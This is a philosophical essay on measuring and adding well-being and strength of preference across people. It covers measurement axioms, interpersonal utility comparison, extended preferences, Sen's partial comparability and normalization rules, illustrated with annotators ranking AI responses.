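McTaggart never explained what it takes for two pleasures to add up to a third. Measurement theory, the study of when numbers can represent quantities, gives an exact answer, and Nebel applies it to well-being. He first distinguishes adding the numbers on a scale from adding the quantities they measure. On the Mohs scale of hardness, diamond is 10, topaz 8 and gypsum 2, but nobody thinks diamond's hardness is the sum of the other two.

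His model is length. Write a ≽ b if rod a is at least as long as rod b, a ○ b for the rod made by laying a and b end to end, and na for n copies of a laid end to end. The rods form an *extensive structure* if they satisfy five axioms:

- Transitivity: if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c.
- Completeness: for any two rods, a ≽ b or b ≽ a.
- Weak associativity: a ○ (b ○ c) is exactly as long as (a ○ b) ○ c.
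- Independence: a ≽ b exactly when a ○ c ≽ b ○ c, and exactly when c ○ a ≽ c ○ b.
- The Archimedean axiom: if a is longer than b, then for any rods c and d there is some number n such that na ○ c ≽ nb ○ d.

The last axiom rules out infinite differences in length. Suppose a is a centimetre longer than b, and d is a metre longer than c. Then a hundred copies of a followed by c are as long as a hundred copies of b followed by d. If d were infinitely longer than c, no number of copies would make up the difference.

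The axioms hold exactly when there is a function u that gives every rod a number such that

- u(a) ≥ u(b) exactly when a ≽ b, and
- u(a ○ b) = u(a) + u(b).

The second line, the *additive representation*, makes a sum of lengths meaningful, because the sum of two rods' lengths is the length of the rod made by joining them end to end. Only the unit is left to choose, so the result is a ratio scale. The structure also fixes the zero, because anything that makes no difference when joined to something else gets the number 0.

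Temperature fails these tests if combining two quantities of water means pouring them together. A litre at 40°C is hotter than ten litres at 39°C. Adding a litre at 0°C to each brings the first to 20°C but leaves the second above 35°C. This reverses their order, which violates independence.

One could avoid this by redefining "combining" so that, for instance, the combination of a body at 10°C and a body at 20°C is any third body at 30°C. Addition would then represent the operation perfectly, but only because someone chose the operation to fit addition. Nebel therefore requires a natural way of combining things, though he leaves "natural" vague.

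### Putting lives together

Nebel looks for a natural way to combine the things that have well-being, and considers four candidates. The first divides every possible life into segments and combines two segments by having one person live them in succession. The sum of your well-being and mine is then the value of a single life that begins with a segment exactly as good as your whole life and continues with one exactly as good as mine.

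Independence now implies that neither the order of the segments nor anything else about how they fit together matters. But many people think a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, even if the two contain equally good parts. Similarly, suppose someone works tirelessly to become an astronaut and then succeeds. If the early years were replaced by equally good years without the ambition or the work, the total wouldn't change, but the later success would seem to mean less.

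The Archimedean axiom implies that, for any wonderful life, enough barely worthwhile segments in sequence would make a better one. Parfit's example of daily injections relies on the same feature of summative theories. One could drop the axiom and measure lives with lists of numbers, but Nebel notes that this leaves a problem for independence. If a wonderful life is better than any number of barely worthwhile segments, and it divides into equally good moments, then each of those moments must also be better than any number of barely worthwhile segments. He finds that implausible, and he also finds it odd that adding across people should depend on adding over time within one person.

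Combining whole lives avoids that dependence. The obvious way to combine them is to imagine different people living them side by side, so that two populations combine into one that contains everybody. But it is hard to say what quantity increases when populations are combined. If it is the goodness of the population, the axioms hold only if one population is better than another exactly when its total well-being is greater. Egalitarians reject this because adding the same third group to two populations can create inequality in one but not the other, and so reverse which is better. Yet many egalitarians say they also care about total well-being, so they need a way to define that total without assuming that a population with a greater total is always better.

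One could say instead that the amount of well-being the population contains grows. Nebel replies that this nearly assumes what it was supposed to explain. No heap of feathers, however large, contains more density than an anvil, and someone who doubts that well-being comes in amounts can also doubt that a population contains an amount of it.

Another option is to ask how good the lives are for the people who live them. Suppose everyone in a small population has a better life than anyone in a large one. Things naturally seem better for the people in the small population, but the large one scores higher on an additive measure if it has enough people. Goodness for people looks more like temperature, which averages when liquids are mixed, than like length, which adds when rods are laid end to end.

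Nebel next considers lives lived in sequence. The philosopher C. I. Lewis suggested comparing two sets of lives by asking which you would prefer if you had to live every life in the set, one after another. You might live Britney Spears's life and then Napoleon's, with no memory of the first during the second. This way of combining lives keeps well-being as something good for a particular person and doesn't require a life's value to be the sum of the values of its parts. But it assumes that a person could survive into an entirely separate life, which some theories of personal identity deny. It also implies that anyone with a good life would be better off living it again, and even better off living it a thousand times.

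The order of the lives might matter too. It seems worse to spend one life fighting for justice and the next destroying what you achieved than to cause injustice first and then make reparations, even if the lives are equally good considered separately. Preferentialists have another difficulty because the person's preferences change between lives. If she has Ana's preferences and then Ben's, it isn't clear whose ranking determines which sequence is better for her.

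The last proposal combines propositions. Some facts, such as your being happy now, are good for you in the most basic way, while others are good for you only because they include one of these. Nebel joins the basic facts with "and". This can't work as it stands, because "you are happy and you are happy" is no better than "you are happy". Some wholes also differ in value from the sum of their parts. A happy childhood followed by a sad adulthood may be worse than the two added together, because it also means your life gets worse over time.

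He fixes this by listing everything basic that the combination implies, including the fact that your life goes downhill, and replacing each item with a proposition that is equally good or bad but doesn't interact with the others. For the accurate and clear answer, the reader's three desires would become three unrelated satisfactions, still worth 4, 3 and 3, and worth 10 together. To add across people, he looks for one person for whom there are unrelated propositions as good as everything that is good for each member of the group.

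The proposal assumes, controversially, that such a person and enough such propositions always exist. If the best things in life consist mostly in how its parts fit together, they may have no unrelated substitutes. The proposal also fails if the basic propositions are too specific. In the extreme case, each describes a complete possible world, so joining any two with "and" produces a contradiction.

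Preferentialists who work with preferences between whole options are already close to this extreme. A person can't get two whole options at once, so these preferentialists can't find a sum of well-being by combining options.

Nebel says he doesn't know whether well-being has a sum, and that philosophers shouldn't assume it does. His doubts seem justified, since even the proposition method, the most flexible of the four, needs an assumption that few people could be confident about. But this concerns how well off people are, and the preferentialist rule for choosing between A and B adds up something else.

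### Steps instead of levels

If two rooms are each at 2°C, Nebel points out that the total of 4 represents the sum of their differences from the freezing point of water. It isn't a temperature of the two rooms together. He compares levels on an interval scale to points on a line with no origin. We can add the distances between the points but not the points themselves.

Strength of preference is a distance of this kind. It tells us how far apart two options are for someone without saying how high up either of them is. There is also a natural way of combining two such distances, which is to make one change after the other. For any person with utilities u,

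[u(B) − u(C)] + [u(A) − u(B)] = u(A) − u(C).

Going from C to B and then from B to A has the same result as going straight from C to A. On Ana's scale, B is at 0, C at 1 and A at 3, so she loses 1 in the first step and gains 3 in the second. Her net gain is 2, the same as going straight from C to A.

The formula is true of any numbers, so it describes Ana's preferences only if the sizes of her steps behave like lengths. If two steps are the same size, and the steps that follow them are the same size as each other, then the combined steps must also be the same size. A measurable value function guarantees this, but Gerasimou's weaker model doesn't. There must also be enough options to lay steps of any given size end to end, and no improvement can be infinitely larger than another. A person who wouldn't exchange her child's life for any number of small comforts doesn't meet that last condition.

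Where the conditions hold, steps have a natural zero. Staying at A is a step of size zero, because combining it with a step before or after it leaves that step's size unchanged. Ana's steps are therefore on a ratio scale, even though her utilities are only on an interval scale. We can say that she prefers A to B three times as strongly as she prefers C to B, but not that she wants A three times as much as she wants C.

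Steps can also add across people if one person's steps can be compared in size with another's. In Nebel's example, if Ann and Bob gain equally and Cat gains twice as much as either, Cat's gain is the sum of theirs. Nobody has to feel both Ann's and Bob's gains for this to be true. Similarly, Ana's preference for A can be divided into three steps of size 1. One cancels Ben's preference for B and another cancels Chloe's, leaving one step in favour of A, which is the total of +1. Two people's mild wishes for a window seat don't combine into one strong wish, but adding them doesn't require that they do.

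The zero points of the people's utility scales also cancel out. In the table below, the last two columns add 10 to both of Ana's utilities and 5 to both of Ben's.

| | A | B | A, new zeros | B, new zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 0 | 13 | 10 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 18 | 17 |

The totals 3 and 18 describe the same response, so neither is an amount of anything the three people have. But A is ahead by 1 in both cases. In general, replace each person i's utility u<sub>i</sub> with ku<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>, where k is any positive number and b<sub>i</sub> can differ from person to person. The sum of the differences becomes

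Σ [(ku<sub>i</sub>(A) + b<sub>i</sub>) − (ku<sub>i</sub>(B) + b<sub>i</sub>)] = k Σ [u<sub>i</sub>(A) − u<sub>i</sub>(B)].

Every b<sub>i</sub> cancels, and the common factor k changes the size of the total without changing its sign. If each person had a different k, the sign could change, as it did when halving Ana's numbers made B the winner. A sum of differences across a fixed group therefore needs unit comparability, which may not be attainable, but it doesn't need a natural zero.

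The philosopher John Broome draws a stronger conclusion from the same algebra. He holds that if people's gains and losses are comparable, the total of their utilities measures the total of their good. Nebel thinks this confuses a stable ranking with a quantity. If we rank people by the logarithms of their heights, the ranking is the same in inches and in metres, but only because it is the ranking by height. It doesn't follow that anyone has such a thing as the logarithm of their height. Similarly, a ranking by total utility is stable for a fixed group because it tracks the sum of gains and losses.

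A preferentialist choosing between A and B can accept this, since she needs only the gains and losses. The old objection from intensity doesn't apply to her rule, because it is about levels. Bosanquet's complaint is harder to dismiss. Within one person, any step can serve as the unit, such as Ana's step from B to C. But choosing a unit for Ana doesn't show which of Ben's steps is the same size.

A well-defined sum might also fail to measure what matters. Suppose one litre of water warms by 5 degrees and another by 7. Heating both takes about as much energy as heating one litre by 12 degrees, so the sum is a good guide to the energy needed. If the second litre is cooking oil, which needs less than half as much energy per degree, the sum is still 12 degrees but is no longer a good guide. We can agree on the size of a degree without knowing how much a degree should count in each case, and the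 same could be true of preferences.

### A fourth person

This way of avoiding a zero works only while the group stays the same. Suppose the group is Ana, Ben and Chloe under option A, and option B adds Dev, who would otherwise never exist. The other three are indifferent between the options. Dev has a utility level under B but none under A, so there is no difference between the two to add to the total. The comparison therefore depends on whether his level under B counts as positive or negative. If it is 2, the total is higher with him. Subtracting 5 from all his utilities, which an interval scale allows, changes it to -3 and makes the total lower with him, although his preferences are unchanged.

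Pruss had this kind of case in mind when he said that utilitarians need a zero. Nebel lists several proposals for the zero level: a life whose addition makes the world neither better nor worse, a life that never gets better or worse over time, the value that lives approach as they become very short, and the value of never existing. These may be different levels. Some philosophers think it can be better for a person to exist even when adding that person is no improvement overall, and others deny that we can compare existing with never existing at all. Choosing one of these levels and calling it zero doesn't make it zero well-being, just as water's freezing point is labelled zero on the Celsius scale but isn't zero temperature.

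For a preferentialist, the obvious candidate for the zero point is a life that the person ranks equal to never having existed. This uses the person's own preferences, but it requires her to have a preference about never existing, and there is disagreement about whether that comparison makes sense.

Adding annotators to a panel doesn't by itself cause this problem. If Dev already exists and joins the other three in comparing A with B, he has a preference between the two options, and the four people form a fixed group for that comparison. If he supplies more labels than the others, that affects his weight, not his zero. The zero matters when the alternatives differ in whose satisfaction counts. A developer would need a zero for each person to tell whether one model's three users were more satisfied in total than another model's four.

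Taking an average doesn't require a non-arbitrary zero, but it does require that people's levels be comparable as well as their differences. Nebel defines the average as the level from which everyone's differences add up to zero. For people at 10, 20 and 60, the average is 30, since −20 − 10 + 30 = 0. Moving the zero shifts the average and all three levels by the same amount, so the average keeps its position relative to them. Multiplying the average by three doesn't produce a sum of well-being, because the result depends on where the zero is.

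Ranking groups by their averages, however, can favor adding people whose lives are horrible. If everyone's life is horrible, adding people whose lives are almost as horrible raises the average, so the larger group counts as better. Nebel reports that, given modest assumptions, any ranking that uses only interval-scale information must count adding a person as good if their well-being is above the average and bad if it is below. He finds this unacceptable and thinks we must either construct a ratio scale of well-being or allow the ranking of outcomes to depend on more than the scale represents.

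## Can strength of preference be compared between two people?

Two friends plan to talk while they exercise. One would rather run and the other would rather walk. If the first hardly cares and the second cares a lot, they should probably walk. Williams uses a case like this in *Affect, desire and interpretation* to show how ordinary it is to compare the strengths of two people's preferences. Yet economists and philosophers have argued for more than a century that such comparisons make no sense. If they are right, a preferentialist can measure how strongly Ana prefers one option to another, and do the same for Ben, but can't add the results, because there is no fact about whether one of Ben's preferences is as strong as one of Ana's.

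Greaves and Lederman think that some comparisons are obviously true. If Donald gives five dollars towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region, he loses far less than the child can expect to gain, and he gives because he believes this. They conclude that a theory of well-being is false if it can't account for any such facts.

### Ann and Bob

The sceptical argument starts from a theory about what makes it true that someone has the preferences she has. On the simplest theory, her choices settle everything. Williams puts it in terms of interpretations. An interpretation of Ann gives a probability to everything she might believe and a utility to everything she might want. It is correct if the option she chooses always has an average utility at least as high as that of any alternative. The argument then has five steps:

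1. Take a correct interpretation of Ann and multiply all her utilities by the same positive number, or add the same number to all of them. Her options stay in the same order, so the new interpretation is also correct.
2. The same is true of Bob.
3. Nothing in the theory ties the two scales together, so we can pair any correct interpretation of Ann with any correct interpretation of Bob.
4. Suppose that in one such pair Ann prefers walking to running by 4 and Bob prefers running to walking by 1. Multiply Bob's utilities by 5. He now prefers running by 5, and the pair is still correct.
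5. Ann's preference is stronger in one correct pair and Bob's is stronger in another, so there is no fact about whose preference is stronger.

Adding a constant has the same effect on levels. If Ann's utility for walking is 7 and Bob's is 2, adding 6 to all of Bob's utilities raises his utility for walking to 8, above Ann's.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the theory. Williams rejects both, and takes the result as a sign that the theory has left something out. There was already some reason to doubt that choices fully determine how strong a person's desires are, since severe depression may stop people from acting on desires that are still strong.

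Earlier sceptics doubted that anyone could find out how two people's feelings compare. Narens and Luce (1983) quote the economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw no means of comparing the amount of feeling in one mind with the amount in another. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins similarly argued that introspection can't tell one person how satisfied another is. Kenneth Arrow went further in 1951, arguing that comparing utilities between people has no meaning at all.

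### No fact, or no way to know?

These two kinds of scepticism call for different evidence. Suppose Ana's preference for A really is three times as strong as Ben's preference for B, but nobody can tell. Anything that tends to vary with strength of preference would help, such as what each would give up, how long they would keep trying, how their bodies react and what they say. Each sign is unreliable because some people complain more readily than others, or have more to give up. But if several signs agreed, they would narrow the range of plausible ratios.

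Evidence of this sort can't answer someone who thinks there is no fact about whose preference is stronger. If Ana's pulse rises three times as much as Ben's, the sceptic can accept the measurement and ask what a pulse has to do with the size of a preference. Answering that takes an argument about what strength of preference is. The sceptic's case would be stronger if incompatible comparisons still fitted equally well after we added everything else that might plausibly matter, such as feelings.

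Anyone who concludes that there is no fact about how two people's strengths of preference compare, because nobody can check, is assuming that uncheckable claims are meaningless. This assumption would also undermine comparisons within one person. When the doctor with five job offers said that moving from Ann Arbor to Boston was a bigger improvement than moving from Boston to San Francisco, none of her choices could confirm it. A sceptic who accepts her report needs another reason to reject comparisons between people.

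### Top, bottom and in between

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that preference theories have a special problem. These theories hold that a person is well off to the extent that the world is as she prefers, whether or not she feels satisfied. If we know only how people rank their options, he thinks we can compare at most three positions: the top, the bottom and everything in between. Suppose Ben and Chloe each rank ten responses. We can match Ben's favourite with Chloe's, but we can't say whether Ben's preferences are better satisfied by his fourth choice than Chloe's are by her seventh. A commitment to fairness or equality doesn't help, because it doesn't tell us how well either person's preferences are satisfied.

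Numerical strengths of preference provide more information for comparing people. Weintraub's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a reply to Hausman's paper of the same title, sets out the rest of Hausman's argument in three steps. First, the only way to compare preferences is the zero-one rule, which gives everyone's best option 1 and everyone's worst option 0. Second, the rule is unfair. Third, a theory of well-being is untenable if it doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons. Hausman concludes that well-being isn't preference satisfaction.

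Despite his paper's title, Hausman accepts that people routinely compare how well off different people are, but he sees little reason to think that they are comparing preference satisfaction. Weintraub replies that Hausman's arguments for the first step fail, and that the third step, if correct, would also count against other plausible theories of the good. The first step seems the weakest, because it requires ruling out every other basis for comparison, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Two of the main candidates for such a basis are feelings and preferences about being other people.

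### Being Laurence and eating fish

Harsanyi tried to derive comparisons between people from preferences themselves, using a richer kind called *extended preferences*. Greaves and Lederman explain the idea with two diners. Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Makena may also have preferences that compare eating meat or fish as herself, with her own tastes, to eating meat or fish as Laurence, with his tastes.

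One person's extended preferences are enough to compare the two diners. Suppose that, of the four possibilities, Makena would most like to be herself eating meat (scored 100) and least like to be Laurence eating meat (scored 0). Suppose her choices between gambles put being herself eating fish at 80 and being Laurence eating fish at 60. If the two have to share a dish, Makena loses 20 and Laurence gains 60 when they choose fish over meat, so they should have the fish.

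Greaves and Lederman argue that Makena can have such preferences even though she couldn't possibly be Laurence. They use an example from the philosopher John Perry, who imagines being in a supermarket and knowing that someone is spilling sugar without realising that it is him. He later learns which of the people in the shop he is. Beliefs can be about who one is as well as about what the world is like, and so can preferences. It also doesn't matter that Makena could never choose to become Laurence, since someone with an incurable illness can still prefer to be well.

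The harder question is whose extended preferences to use. Harsanyi thought everyone's would be the same once we described the options fully. If Olga would rather be an academic who loves academic life and Neil would rather be a banker who loves high earnings, Harsanyi would say we have left out the upbringing and genes that produced each taste. He thought Olga and Neil would agree about which option is better if we included these causes. Greaves and Lederman, following John Broome, reply that the same causes have also shaped how Olga and Neil judge the options. Olga places little value on a life of high earnings, even one that includes a love of high earnings and an upbringing that explains it.

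If extended preferences differ, they can conflict with the preferentialist's own theory. Suppose Olga and Neil each have one of the two jobs. Both think an academic needs patience, which Neil has, and a banker needs nerve, which Olga has. Their extended preferences are:

| | Olga | Neil |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Being Neil, an academic | Being Olga, a banker |
| Second | Being Olga, an academic | Being Neil, a banker |
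| Third | Being Olga, a banker | Being Neil, an academic |
| Worst | Being Neil, a banker | Being Olga, an academic |

Olga would rather be an academic than a banker in her own life, and Neil would rather be a banker than an academic in his. Both would rather be Olga as a banker than Neil as a banker, and both would rather be Neil as an academic than Olga as an academic. A preference theory therefore implies that Olga the academic is better off than Olga the banker, who is better off than Neil the banker, who is better off than Neil the academic, who is better off than Olga the academic. These comparisons can't form a ranking because they are circular.

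This is one instance of a general pattern that Greaves and Lederman describe. The pattern depends on Olga and Neil each rejecting the other's preferences about the other's own life. Assuming that both are rational doesn't rule this out, because ordinary requirements of consistency and full information allow it. Olga might think so little of bankers' tastes that, if she had them, she would want them frustrated.

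One could require a rational person's extended preferences to match the facts about who is better off. Greaves and Lederman think this leads to one of two problems. If rational people can still disagree about whether it is better to be Olga or Neil, there can't be a fact about which of them is better off, because some rational person's preferences would fail to match it. With enough people, hardly any two lives would be comparable. If rational people can't disagree, then what Robert would rationally prefer depends on what Sarah would rationally prefer, even if he has nothing to do with her. The theory also becomes circular, because rational preferences must match the facts about well-being, and what rational people prefer determines those facts.

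### One dissenter

If extended preferences can differ between people, we need a rule for combining them. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, examine a rule from the legal scholar Matthew Adler: one life is at least as good as another only if everybody's extended preferences rank it at least as high. Under this rule, if even one rational person thinks education is bad for people, a life with more education is not better than an otherwise identical life with less. In any sizeable country, somebody will disagree about nearly every pair of lives.

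They then prove that the problem goes well beyond Adler's rule. Their Spinelessness Theorem covers any rule that turns people's extended preferences into one ranking of lives and meets these conditions:

- Every life is at least as good as itself.
- If everyone prefers one life to another, it is better.
- If one life is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
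- How two lives compare depends only on how people rank those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- The rule treats people equally, although it may give each person's preferences special weight in comparisons between her own possible lives.
- The rule works for a wide variety of extended preferences. For any four of the lives in question, it can handle any combination of rankings that people might have.

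Under any such rule, if one person prefers one of these lives to another, the second can't be better than the first, even if everyone else thinks it is.

The theorem is related to Arrow's result about voting, but it doesn't assume that every pair of lives is comparable, so it still holds if a few pairs are not. Using strengths as well as rankings doesn't help either. Makena's preferences over gambles determine her extended utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, and the same is true of Laurence's. Adding the two sets of numbers would require a common unit, which is what extended preferences were supposed to provide.

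Greaves and Lederman advise giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives, because they know of no good argument for it here. A rule could then score each life by its position in each person's ranking and add the scores. But anyone who accepts such a rule could apply it to Ana's and Ben's ordinary rankings, without asking what it would be like to be someone else.

Adler has also revised what an extended preference is. According to Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, Harsanyi's observer imagines living another person's life with that person's preferences. Adler objects that someone born in 1980 can't imagine being a person born in the first century BC, because her time of birth is essential to who she is. Adler's observer stays herself and asks what she would prefer to happen to the other person, out of unreserved sympathy for them.

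Gandjour thinks Adler's account faces a dilemma. If a sympathetic observer always defers to what the other person wants, she will rank that person's possible lives exactly as Harsanyi's observer would. If she sometimes overrules them, Adler needs a theory of when she may. Greaves and Lederman have a more basic objection. They read Adler's extended preferences as beliefs about who is better off, and if well-being is based on preferences, such beliefs can't be what makes one person better off than another. Adler's account may still be a sensible way for an observer to form a judgement, but it doesn't give the preferentialist the facts that would make the judgement true.

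### Bob and Bob*

We could also look at what we already do when we make sense of people's behaviour, instead of asking them about one another's lives. Gandjour describes the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that we can't interpret other people without comparing their minds to ours. Weintraub objected that this only forces us to put everyone's utilities between the same two endpoints, which doesn't measure how strong anyone's preferences are. Rossi replied that interpreters also rely on the belief that other people would have the same preferences in the same circumstances, which would allow comparisons if the belief is justified. But Gandjour points out that the people we want to compare are usually in different circumstances, and Rossi's principle doesn't provide a way to compare them then.

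Williams also starts from interpretation, but adds feelings to the facts that an interpreter has to make sense of. He compares two men whose life histories are as similar as possible, except that Bob hates running and most other things, while Bob* loves running and most other things. Both choose running over television, Bob because he finds it less awful and Bob* because he finds it even more delightful. If any comparison between people is true, Bob* wants to run more than Bob does. But they make the same choices, because Bob*'s utilities are Bob's with the same amount added to each.

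Williams defended a theory in 2020 on which the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes him most reasonable, given his evidence and how he is disposed to act. Reasonable people want things in proportion. For example, it would be unreasonable to prefer granary bread to white bread as strongly as one prefers sitting in a warm room to being tortured to death. This gives interpreters a reason to favor some scales over others. But Bob and Bob* have the same evidence and make the same choices, so the same desires would be most reasonable for both, and the theory wrongly implies that their desires to run are equally strong.

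The difference is in how they feel. Williams therefore proposes a norm that connects desires to *valence*, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Under this norm, a person's belief that something is the case should carry a feeling of a given strength only if she desires that thing for its own sake with the same strength. The feeling should be pleasant if the desire is positive and unpleasant if it is negative.

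The norm doesn't specify which of the two a person should change when they don't match. Someone who enjoys other people's suffering should stop enjoying it, and his enjoyment gives him no reason to want more of it. Williams prefers this view to the philosopher Adam Pautz's suggestion that pleasant experiences give us reasons to desire things. We often feel bad about honest criticism even when we want it, and we should usually let the bad feeling go.

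The norm distinguishes Bob from Bob* because Bob's feelings about running are unpleasant and Bob*'s are pleasant. Giving them the same desires would make at least one of them incoherent. Williams thinks an interpreter should care more about this kind of coherence than about whether the desires are reasonable, so the interpreter should assign Bob* the stronger desires even if they are stronger than they ought to be.

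However, this case tests only levels. Suppose Bob's utilities are −2 for running and −5 for television, and Bob*'s are 8 and 5. Each prefers running by 3, so replacing one man with the other wouldn't change the sum of strengths. A test for units would need someone like Bill, whose utilities are three times Bob's, −6 for running and −15 for television. He makes the same choices as Bob but prefers running by 9. Williams's norm seems to cover Bill too, because it requires the strength of feelings to match the strength of desires. If Bill satisfies the norm, he is three times as miserable as Bob when watching television.

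But "three times as miserable" compares Bill's feelings with Bob's, and Williams assumes that such comparisons make sense. He draws on the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's model, which gives each feeling a position on two dimensions, valence and arousal, and supposes that everyone's feelings belong to the same space, just as everyone's colour experiences might. A sceptic could divide all of Bill's feelings by three as easily as all his desires, and Jevons thought we couldn't compare different people's feelings. Williams adds that valence directs behaviour even when we aren't deliberating, as when someone absent-mindedly eats the chocolate she was saving. But this shows only which of her feelings are stronger than others. Like her choices, it doesn't fix a unit for comparing their strength with that of someone else's feelings.

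Feelings depend on brains and bodies, so comparing those gives us some evidence of how strongly different people feel. If two people's nervous systems are alike and respond alike, it would be strange if one of them felt everything three times as strongly as the other. Williams's assumption is therefore reasonable for people who are physically similar, but it is less clear what to say about people who aren't.

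Feelings can also be poor guides to what people want. Williams discusses Sally, who devotes much of her life to fighting climate change but gets angrier at someone who cuts in front of her in a queue than she does about the climate. He attributes part of the difference to arousal, since a queue-jumper calls for an immediate response and climate change doesn't, and accepts that the rest may be mild irrationality. That seems right about Sally, but if such mismatches are common, we can't infer the strength of most preferences from the feelings that accompany them. For example, an annotator who thinks one proof is slightly cleaner than another may feel almost nothing about it.

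Hausman would raise a different objection. According to Gandjour, he holds that a preference theory should not count the effects of preference satisfaction on people's mental states, because those effects don't matter morally on such a theory. Williams can answer that he is counting desires, and that feelings matter only because they help determine how strong a desire is.

A preferentialist could also say that strength of preference doesn't have to consist in anything else. Greaves and Lederman suggest treating it as a basic fact that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another child does, and they think this option deserves more attention than it has had. It avoids the indeterminacy argument by rejecting the idea that choices settle everything, but it doesn't help us work out which child wants the scoop more.

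### A range of units

Most of these replies would at best give us rough comparisons, but the economist Amartya Sen showed around 1970 that rough comparisons can be enough. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, he considers the claim that the total welfare of the Romans fell when Rome burned while Nero played his fiddle. If we could choose any units we liked for each person's welfare, we could make Nero's pleasure outweigh all the other Romans' suffering. But we can conclude that the total fell without knowing exactly how Nero's unit compares with everyone else's, as long as we can rule out the extreme ratios.

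Sen's *partial comparability* is a method for ranking options when we don't know exactly which units to use for each person's strength of preference. We first decide which sets of units are admissible, meaning we can't rule them out. One option ranks above another if it has the larger total under every admissible set. If their order changes from one admissible set to another, we leave them unranked.

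In the earlier example with three annotators, Ana prefers A with strength 3, while Ben and Chloe each prefer B with strength 1. We assume for now that Ben and Chloe have the same unit and that Ana's is k times as large. The total in favour of A is then 3k − 2, so A wins whenever k is more than two thirds. If we know only that k is between 0.8 and 1.5, the total is between 0.4 and 2.5, and A wins for any k in that range. If k could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, the total could be anything from −0.5 to 4, and we can't rank the two responses.

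A developer who can't decide between A and B might still be able to reject a third response, D. Suppose Ana prefers A to D by 5, and Ben and Chloe each prefer D to A by 1. The total in favour of A is then 5k − 2, which is positive even when k is as low as 0.5, so the developer can reject D.

It is harder to get a ranking if everyone's unit is uncertain. Say we have put all three people on a provisional scale, but each person's true unit could be up to m times larger or smaller than we think. Let G be the total strength of the preferences for A on the provisional scale and L the total for B. In the worst case for A, we have overestimated everyone who prefers A and underestimated everyone who prefers B by the full factor, so the total is G/m − Lm. A is certain to win only if

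G/L > m².

For the three annotators, G/L is 3/2, so m has to be less than about 1.22. A still wins if we could be wrong by 20 per cent, but if we could be wrong by 30 per cent, we can't say which option wins. With a larger majority, the result can hold despite much larger errors. If a thousand people prefer A by 1 and ten people prefer B by 1, G/L is 100, and A wins even if every unit could be wrong by a factor of nine.

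The method doesn't supply the range of values for k. A sceptic who thinks there is no fact about how different people's units compare won't rule out any value, so they can rank one option above another only when nobody has the opposite preference. Anyone else has to get the range from evidence about the people or from a theory of what strength of preference is.

How we can use the range also depends on why we have one. If Ana's unit has a definite size that we don't know, we can give each possible size a probability and choose the response with the higher expected total. If the unit has no definite size within the range, there is nothing to assign probabilities to, so A and B remain unranked.

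Even if there is a fact about how people's units compare, averaging over uncertainty about it can give different results depending on whose unit is held fixed. Suppose Ana prefers A by 2 instead of 3, Ben and Chloe each prefer B by 1, and Ana's unit is equally likely to be half or twice as large as theirs. Measured in their unit, hers averages 1.25, so the expected total is 2 × 1.25 − 2 = +0.5, and A wins. Measured in Ana's unit, each of theirs is equally likely to be 2 or 0.5, which also averages 1.25, so the expected total is 2 − 2 × 1.25 = −0.5, and B wins. The probabilities are the same in both calculations. To average properly, we would need a standard independent of all three people's units, such as a scale of felt intensity that applies to everyone.

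## Can a rule for rescaling replace a real comparison?

If we can't find out how Ana's unit compares with Ben's, we could instead choose everyone's unit by a fixed rule. The total in favour of A over B is then

Σ [u<sub>i</sub>(A) − u<sub>i</sub>(B)] / s<sub>i</sub>,

where s<sub>i</sub> is whatever the rule counts as one unit for person i. The main candidates are:

| Rule | One unit for person i |
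|---|---|
| Equal range | The gap between her best and worst options |
| Equal variance | The standard deviation of her utilities |
| Equal budget of points | The sum of her utilities, measured from her worst option |
| Willingness to pay | The utility to her of one more dollar |
| Just-noticeable differences | The smallest difference in utility that she notices |

Halving Ana's numbers doesn't change the result under any of the five rules, because s<sub>i</sub> halves too and the quotient stays the same. But the rules can give different winners for the same people, so choosing between them requires a further reason.

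### A third response

Equal range is the zero-one rule, which the mathematician John Isbell proposed before Hausman discussed it. Hausman thought the rule works only if there is a limit to how good or bad things can get for each person. Without one, every option is infinitely far from the top and bottom of everyone's scale, which he thought made comparison impossible.

If A and B are the only options, Ana's scores are 1 for A and 0 for B, and Ben's and Chloe's are the reverse, so B wins by 2 to 1. The rule amounts to a majority vote when there are only two options, because it gives each person's preferred option a 1 and the other a 0. B would still win if Ana's preference were a thousand times as strong.

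Suppose the developer adds a response, C, which Ana thinks is as bad as B and which Ben and Chloe loathe.

| | A | B | C | A, rescaled | B, rescaled | C, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | −9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1 | −9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 2.8 | 2 | 0 |

A now wins by 0.8. Adding C has reversed the result, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B and nobody ranks C first.

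Ben can reverse the result again by lying. If he claims that A is as bad as C, his score for A falls from 0.9 to 0, and B wins by 2 to 1.9. Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that if a rule rescales people's utilities, respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one person decide everything, then irrelevant options can affect the result and people can gain by lying.

There is a case for letting C matter. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) open *Relative Utilitarianism* by quoting an argument that, if we have only people's preferences, we can learn how strongly someone prefers one option to another only by bringing in other options. With A and B alone, we know nothing about how much Ben cares. When we add C, which he hates, we learn that the gap between A and B is a tenth of the gap between B and C for him.

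This explains why Ben's opinion of C is relevant, but he would have the same opinion if C were not on offer. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) therefore distinguishes *narrow* rules, which rescale separately for each decision, from *broad* rules, which rescale once over all the decisions that might come up. The paper is mostly about comparing moral theories, but the mathematics is the same for people.

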